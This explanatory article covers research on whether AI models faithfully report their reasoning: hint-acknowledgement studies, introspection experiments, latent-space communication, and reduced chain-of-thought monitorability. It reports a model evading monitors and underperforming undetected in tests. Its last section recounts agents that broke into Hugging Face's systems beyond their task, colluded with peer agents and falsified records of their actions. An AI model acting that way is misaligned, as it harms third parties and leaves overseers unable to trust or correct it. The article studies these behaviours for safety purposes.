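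This conclusion depends on the tracing being more accurate than the model's own account, and the researchers were able to test the tracing. The feature for "6 plus 9" also became active when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The year is the volume number plus 1959, so its last digit comes from adding 6 and 9. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

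In another case, the model's explanation matched its internal processing much better. The researchers described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested visual disturbances, explaining that the case looked like preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active inside the model before it answered, although the word wasn't in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model's most likely suggestion became loss of appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile-duct problem.

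Neither example shows how often such explanations are true. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their case studies from the successes. But the two cases suggest that a model that has learned to explain itself as people do will be right when it happens to work as people do. The explanation borrowed from doctors was accurate because the model, like them, went from symptoms to a diagnosis and from there to further symptoms. If this is correct, a mind that perceives by radar and has learned to talk from human books would be unreliable about its own reasons, because its methods would resemble ours less often.

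### Hints that go unmentioned

Many recent models write out a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. This might be more faithful than an explanation given afterwards, since the model can use what it has written. Researchers test this by giving the model a reason they already know about:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option.
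3. If the hint changes the answer, check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often models acknowledged hints that had influenced their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone does not explain the omissions.

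*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, giving 41,832 answers. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about 29% of the times a model received one. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. How developers had trained a model mattered more to this rate than the model's size. These rates may not apply to the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, because the paper did not test them.

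How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 53.9% of hints in which somebody suggested an answer, but only 35.5% of those that appealed to consistency with an earlier answer. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints to logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that reports nearly all hints of one kind can evidently recognise and describe a hint. Perhaps it had learned to comment on misleading hints but to treat helpful ones as part of the question.

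Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is hard. For example, "The professor says B, but let me work it out" mentions the hint but not any effect it had. In separate work, Young found that three automatic methods of judging the same 10,276 cases gave overall acknowledgement rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. On hints that suggested an answer, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance. These disagreements are too small to explain the differences between the best and worst models, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

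Young also searched for keywords and found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. He infers that models recognise a hint's influence and then suppress this in the answer. The gap shows that information the model has written down often doesn't reach the user. But "suppress" may be too strong, because answers are supposed to be short, and people who look up a fact don't always mention where they found it.

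Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, point out that a chain of thought can be useful to someone watching for misbehaviour even if it is not fully faithful, because it only has to contain signs of misbehaviour, not a complete account of the computation. But those signs can be absent. When Chen and colleagues trained models with rewards for exploiting hints, the models' chains of thought mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

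### Noticing a planted thought

It is easier to notice that a single concept is active than to explain a sum, which requires knowledge of a whole process. Jack Lindsey, who led the work on addition, tested whether a model can notice this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might plant a thought, and he asked whether it noticed one.

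When researchers planted the pattern for capital letters in Claude Opus 4.1, it reported a thought connected with loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about the subject, so it couldn't have inferred the answer from its own text. With the best settings, it identified the planted concept about 20% of the time, and it rarely claimed to notice anything when nothing had been planted. A positive report was therefore fairly good evidence of a planted concept, but little could be concluded when the model reported nothing.

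In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also planted the pattern for bread in its earlier activations, the model tended to accept the word as intended and make up a reason for it. It was apparently checking what had been active earlier, which is a real form of access, but the reason it gave was false.

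Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has internal patterns that help it recognise whether it knows about something. When asked what sport a person with an unfamiliar name plays, it says it can't tell. So a model may have useful information about whether it knows an answer but almost none about how it calculates one.

These experiments don't test a model's descriptions of what an experience is like. Researchers can plant the pattern for "shouting" and compare it with the model's report, but they have no independent record of an experience to compare with a description. Josh Batson, another Anthropic researcher, told Scientific American that no conversation with a model could settle whether it is conscious, because the model can play a character who talks about consciousness just as it can play a Parisian.

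### Reasoning that people cannot read

The addition example shows a lack of access, and the hint studies show models omitting things they could have mentioned. Neither shows a missing concept, but these tests, like the auditing game, could hardly have found one, because researchers can check a model's account only against a reason they already understand.

Models might be more likely to have reasons for which people have no concept if they stopped reasoning in words. Reasoning in words has practical drawbacks. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that reason in activations, points out that many of the words in a chain of thought are there for grammar and continuity rather than to solve the problem. A model also has to reduce a long list of numbers to a single word or word fragment at each step. The survey calls activations "machine-native" and notes that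 people can't read them directly.

*Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to messages between two models. In its system, Interlat, one model plans a household task in a text-based simulation, such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. It sends the other model the activations from its last layer, one list of numbers for each word of the plan, instead of the usual English text. A small trained adapter converts the activations for the receiving model, which carries out the task.

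The table gives the success rates when the receiver was a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| What the receiver got | Tasks of a familiar type | Tasks of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| The sender's activations | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| The plan in English | 64.3% | 62.4% |
| No message | 62.1% | 62.2% |
| Activations from a different task | 61.4% | 61.9% |
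| Random numbers with similar overall statistics | 65.7% | 64.9% |

Activations worked better than English here, but on new tasks random numbers (last row) did almost as well as the real activations, so most of the small gain can't have come from anything the sender conveyed. The difference was larger for a receiver based on Meta's Llama model, which succeeded on 70.9% of new tasks with the real activations and 64.9% with the random numbers.

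The Llama receiver did equally well when trained on activations from Qwen, a separately developed model. This shows that one model can learn to use another's internal states, at least when both learned from large amounts of human text. People may still have been able to understand the content, because the sender produced each list of numbers while choosing an English word, so every full-length message came with an English plan. A later version compressed the message to as few as eight lists and cut the delay by a factor of up to 24. It has no word-by-word plan for a person to read alongside the message, but the content might still be as ordinary as "the mug is in the cupboard".

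Du and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility study, and their models are small. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial system released in September 2026, uses a related method. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses "recurrent depth", which lets a model pass its activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word. Some of its reasoning therefore never appears in language. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited how far Astra does this, and criticised The Information, which broke the story, for causing undue alarm.

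OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *Monitorability* here means how far the chain of thought contains evidence of the model's misbehaviour, according to the system card passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. The card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* notes.

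Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information and better able to control what its chain of thought contained. The trade publication Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of this control and Sol scored 16.1%. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and its sabotage, which the testers had requested, sometimes went unnoticed.

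These results show that Astra can withhold its reasons, but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI stresses that the findings come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that evasion may work mainly on tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra may behave better, but its misbehaviour may also have been harder to detect if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought.

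*GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the release, reports but doubts OpenAI's claim that the decrease has little or nothing to do with recurrent depth. If the decrease only means that Astra has become better at choosing what to write, its unwritten reasons may be ordinary. But if important steps now take place only in activations, people will need to translate them, and some may have no English equivalent.

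### Working out a motive from an AI's own words

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents left a huge written record, which offered an unusual chance to find out what a group of AI systems had been trying to do.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days spent at OpenAI studying that record. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged without permission. Many of the agents had been given accidentally impossible tasks. These agents wrongly believed that an automated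 scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the intended way.

The investigators judged that about 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer or get its code, and that roughly 30% were mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The break-in alone would not have been enough to distinguish these goals, since both searches could begin with the same actions.

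The agents' actions support this reading. Near the end of their runs, some took risks to collect information about the scorer that would reach the other agents only after they themselves had stopped. An agent interested only in finishing its own task had nothing to gain from this. In their chains of thought, the agents also described it as a way of helping their "peers". A stated motive is more believable when the agent has also taken risks that fit it.

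The agents were also strikingly candid. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one continued anyway, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it". They worked hard on ways to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages, but they showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. One questioned whether its thoughts were logged at all. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have left their reasoning alone because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, so they had not learned to write them with a scorer in mind. That may be part of why their words were informative.

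The record was in English, but it still needed interpreting. The agents wrote in clipped phrases and made up their own terms, such as "poisoned" for an agent that had seen an answer it wasn't supposed to have. Like Quine's linguist, the investigators began with a translation that fitted what they had seen so far. They took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a project, then learned from more transcripts that it was part of an agent's name. They never worked out the meaning of a few phrases, such as "binding the forge". These look like technical shorthand that the investigators lacked the context to understand, and there is no particular reason to think that they expressed an alien concept.

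The amount of text was a bigger obstacle. Many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long, so the investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. These AI readers made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change an innocent-sounding label, and the AI reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the readers had misled them on purpose, though they saw no specific sign of it.

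The 60% figure depends on the agents' words, an AI's reading of those words and the investigators' spot checks. The investigators add that the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. They also found very little reasoning about hiding from humans, but the hint studies suggest caution about that finding, because a model can be influenced by something without writing it down.

Some agents may have had no definite motive. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and acted on a broad hope of finding something useful to share. A person who joined a crowd might give an equally vague explanation, and it could be accurate.

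An experiment could distinguish between the two main motives better than more reading could. Researchers could run copies of the agents in a sealed simulation and give them a full description of how the scorer worked. Agents that had only wanted to understand the scorer should then stop searching, while those that wanted solutions should continue. The investigators could not try this with the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and closed it to researchers.
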